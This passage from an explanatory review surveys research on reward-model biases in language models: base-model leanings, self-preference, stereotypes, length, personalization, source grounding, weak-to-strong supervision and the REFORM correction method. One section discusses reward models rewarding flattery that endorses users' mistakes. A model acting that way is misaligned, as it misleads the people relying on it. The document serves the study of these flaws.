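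When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. But even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.7 against 2.3 on average). The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

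The models also differed on words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, but in the same direction for both kinds of prompt. This pattern looks more like a general tendency to score certain words high than a difference in values.

The difference between Llama and Gemma exists before any reward training. The pretrained-only versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already show it in the probabilities they give to agency and communion words. To compare the post-trained versions across their shared vocabulary, Christian and colleagues scored each token by

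score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The second factor is the log-ratio that DPO uses as an implicit reward. The first keeps out tokens that neither model would write. If Llama gives a word a probability of 40% and Gemma gives it 10%, the word scores 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion has a log-ratio ten times as large, but its score is practically zero. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" came top with 0.50, and "Love" came second from bottom with −0.39, just above a formatting mark.

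The difference between Llama and Gemma models showed no sign of fading with scale in a test by Christian and colleagues. They compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations. The gap widened with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. However, the test used only one prompt and two words, and the gap could widen just because larger models put more probability on their top answer.

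To test whether preference data removes this gap, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the post-trained Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On the 77,000 pairs of the cleaned Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed at first but stopped changing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. The team also trained on four sizes of a different dataset, and the two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen leaned even further toward communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the other families.

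Another developer's Llama and Gemma models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But that developer used a training method designed to preserve the base model's language ability, which may also have preserved its leanings. In their own training runs, Christian and colleagues used only small models and low-rank adaptation, a method that adjusts relatively few weights. Every run used far fewer than the 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. So it is uncertain how much data a developer needs to remove a base model's leanings, especially in larger models.

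It is also debatable whether a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is an error. It is a concern because the developer never chose it and the preference labels contain little information about it.

### Preference for the base model's own answers

A reward model may also favour text that resembles its base model's writing. Malik and colleagues tested this with 977 prompts, each answered by eight language models. Because reward models score on different scales, they converted the scores to ranks and compared how the reward models ranked the same answers. This comparison removes the effect of quality, because if answers from a language model such as Tulu are simply good, all the reward models should rank them high.

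Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and reward models built on each of the other families also favored that family's answers. The effect was small but statistically significant. Training on the Tulu preference pairs, some of which contain Tulu's own answers, increased the preference for Tulu. The base model still had an effect when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. They did not break the results down by model size.

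A reward model's bias toward answers from its own model family should matter little in best-of-N, where one policy writes all the candidates. It matters more when a developer uses the reward model to choose training data from several models' answers, since the selection will tilt toward that family.

### Stereotypes

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* examines 16 dedicated reward models and 11 DPO policies. Its main test of stereotypes gives a short context and two sensible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The first-generation Skywork 8B model chose the continuation that goes against the stereotype 36% of the time for gender and 42% for professions, but 57% for race and 60% for religion. Its overall rate was 49%, which looks neutral because these differences offset each other.

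Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none favoured the opposite. The same was true of stereotypes about professions. On race, seven models leaned toward stereotypes and seven against. Of the 13 models with a RewardBench score, the seven that scored highest were the seven that leaned against racial stereotypes.

Reward models with better benchmark scores tend to show less racial stereotyping but not less gender stereotyping. The link with race may have little to do with the quality of the reward model, because it disappears among models from the same base-model family. The study does not isolate the effect of model size. Of the five models it examines closely, the 70B one had the highest RewardBench score, but like the other four, it favoured gender stereotypes, and it did not rank first on any test of safety, moral norms or ethics.

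Some apparent failures came from the wording of a test. On one set of everyday moral choices, the 70B model scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of pairs, but in 99.6% when the prompt explicitly asked for an acceptable action. The model could already identify the acceptable action, so a larger base model would not have been the remedy.

The stereotype results are also sensitive to wording, though their direction mostly held for gender, race and professions. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most strongly of the five models, but at first it seemed to do so at the expense of coherence, scoring an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reduced this to 13%, but also removed the model's overall preference for continuations that go against stereotypes.

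Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM scored sentences with male and female pronouns almost equally in a test based on occupations, but in the continuation test it preferred gender stereotypes more strongly than the other four models did.

### Length and flattery

Annotators and voters often choose the longer answer, so a reward model that favours length may be predicting its labels well. The best evidence on size comes from RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style. In 2024, a 340B model beat the leading 8B model on them by about ten points, but it also had different training data, so its lead may not be due to size. The second-generation Skywork 8B model's overall RM-Bench average is high enough that it must have scored at least 78% on the hard comparisons, even if it got all the others right. The first generation used the same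 base model and scored more than 30 points lower on them, so the improvement must come mostly from better data.

Flattery is a similar problem, because people who enjoy praise or agreement may label an answer that endorses their mistake as the better one. Christian and colleagues cite *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) among several studies of how reward models can introduce unintended biases. Larger models could reduce or worsen the problem, since they are more likely to detect both that the user is wrong and what the user would like to hear. Neither RewardBench 2 nor RM-Bench tests for flattery separately, so the size comparisons on them do not show which effect is stronger.

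### When the reward model doesn't know what the user wants

A reward model can also fail because the information it needs is missing. *Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 questions from real users about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that follows the list and a rejected answer that avoids it. Human raters gave the chosen answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones about 1.5.

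The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three domains. Larger models were not reliably better, as these averages over the domains show:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama | 66.9 (1B) | 66.8 (3B) | 68.5 (8B) |
| InternLM2 | 54.4 (1.8B) | 70.9 (7B) | 65.9 (20B) |
| R3 (judge) | 65.9 (4B) | 68.1 (8B) | 69.6 (14B) |
| mR3 (judge) | 65.7 (4B) | 66.0 (8B) | 63.8 (14B) |

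But in these tests, the reward models were given only the question and the answers, with no information about the user. No model, however capable, could have predicted from that how the user's preferences differed from most people's. The models still scored above chance because personal preferences overlap with general ones, and probably also because the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. Raters scored the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.9 to 5.0.

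When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's list, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. The test was easy because the model had written the answers from the same lists, but the result shows that the missing information accounts for most of the errors.

In practice, a developer would have the user's history rather than a list of wishes. Pasting that history into the prompt lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, often exceeding the original scores, when a separate model first inferred likely criteria from the history. Inferring what someone wants from their past questions depends on a model's ability, so larger models might be better at it.

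Accuracy on the benchmark is only weakly related to results in use. Across six scalar reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO training. The 1.8B InternLM2 model had the lowest accuracy of the six but ranked second in answer quality with both methods.

### Judging whether sources support an answer

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines how well answers use their sources, which ordinary rewards do not measure. Suppose four answers all correctly give the year 1945. One cites two independent sources, one cites three pages that copy the same source, one ignores a retrieved page that disagrees, and one cites the disagreeing page as support. A reward based only on correctness gives all four the same score. Of 256 real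 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had passed a correctness check, 85 failed because their supporting sources were not independent.

The benchmark CSEG-Bench has 1,160 cases. The judge applies a series of checks in order, such as whether a claim has a citation, whether it has several independent sources, and whether the answer handles conflicts between sources properly. The first failed check determines a label from 1 to 6, and an answer that passes every check gets 7. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right label at its best tested reasoning setting.

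| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33B | 52.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21B | 52.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 59.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 30.1 |
| Hy3 | 295B | 75.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 4B | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 8B | 83.3 |

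Larger models usually score higher within a family, but size is a poor predictor of scores across families. GLM-5.3-Flash beats a model with five times as many parameters, and Gemma-4-31B scores below Qwen3-4B. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 24.9% to 52.3%, but GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 41.6% when it went from medium to high reasoning effort and produced six times as much text.

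Training had a much larger effect. Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate correct judgements by Qwen3-32B, then used GRPO to reward verdicts that matched the labels. Qwen3-4B's accuracy more than doubled, and GLM-5.3-Flash was the only untrained model that did better. Doubling the size of the trained model did not raise accuracy further. The untrained models were also given the written criteria, so the improvement came from practice in applying them.

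The training cases were built the same way as the benchmark, though with different questions, so the trained models may have partly learned how the cases were made. But training with the 4B reward model also improved a policy, Qwen3-8B. The average label Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its answers rose from 2.8 to 4.2, and the share labeled 5 or higher rose from 19% to 40%.

### Labels from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers tested whether a strong base model can overcome poor labels. They trained a small reward model on half of the comparisons from a mixture of ChatGPT's preference data, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. Each label was a probability, so if the small model assigned a 70% probability to one response being preferred, the larger model's target was 0.7.

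The measure of success is the share of the gap that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on the original labels. For example, if the weak model scored 60%, the student 63% and the ceiling were 75%, the student would have recovered 20% of the gap. On ChatGPT's preference data, strong students recovered little of the gap, though they would have come close to the ceiling if ability were all that mattered. They must therefore have learned many of the weak model's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

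Later studies also change the data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), weak reward models label new data for a strong model, which receives only the winner and loser of each pair, not a probability. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains a weak supervisor, a strong student and a strong ceiling model in each of several domains and evaluates them under a shift in preferences. The shift matters because a student that beats its supervisor on familiar pairs may only have fitted that domain better.

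The weak-to-strong problem becomes more pressing as policies produce work that people, and the models they trust, cannot judge well.

### Training the errors away

None of this means that such errors are permanent. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a method called REFORM, in which a reward model helps find its own mistakes and then trains on them:

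1. Train a reward model on preference pairs in the usual way.
2. Look for good answers that it scores too low. A policy trained on the same preferences writes an answer, and at each step the system picks, from the policy's most likely next tokens, one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent.
3. Look for bad answers that it scores too high. Here a policy trained on flipped preferences writes the answer, and the system picks tokens that raise the reward.
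4. Keep an altered answer only if it reverses the ranking of the original pair, then add the corrected pair to the data and train a new reward model.

The search covers only the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which Pathmanathan and Huang expect to influence training the most. The final dataset is about 10% larger than the original.

REFORM was tested on two safety datasets, with reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. A language model altered the test answers by adding needless length, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones or those from a rival method that used about eight times the original data. REFORM did slightly worse only when harmful words were capitalized.

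Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be chance. Policies trained or selected with the new reward models were about as good as before, or slightly better.

Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the result is robust to every change, since no search can generate all possible failures. More fundamentally, REFORM relies on the original preferences to decide which answers are good. It can fix cases where the reward model departs from its labels, such as a harmful answer that gets a high score because of a misspelling. But if the labels favour flattery or a stereotype, the policy trained on them will probably do so too, and the search will count its answers as good. Correcting those errors would require new human judgements, which Pathmanathan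 and Huang suggest collecting on the examples the search finds.
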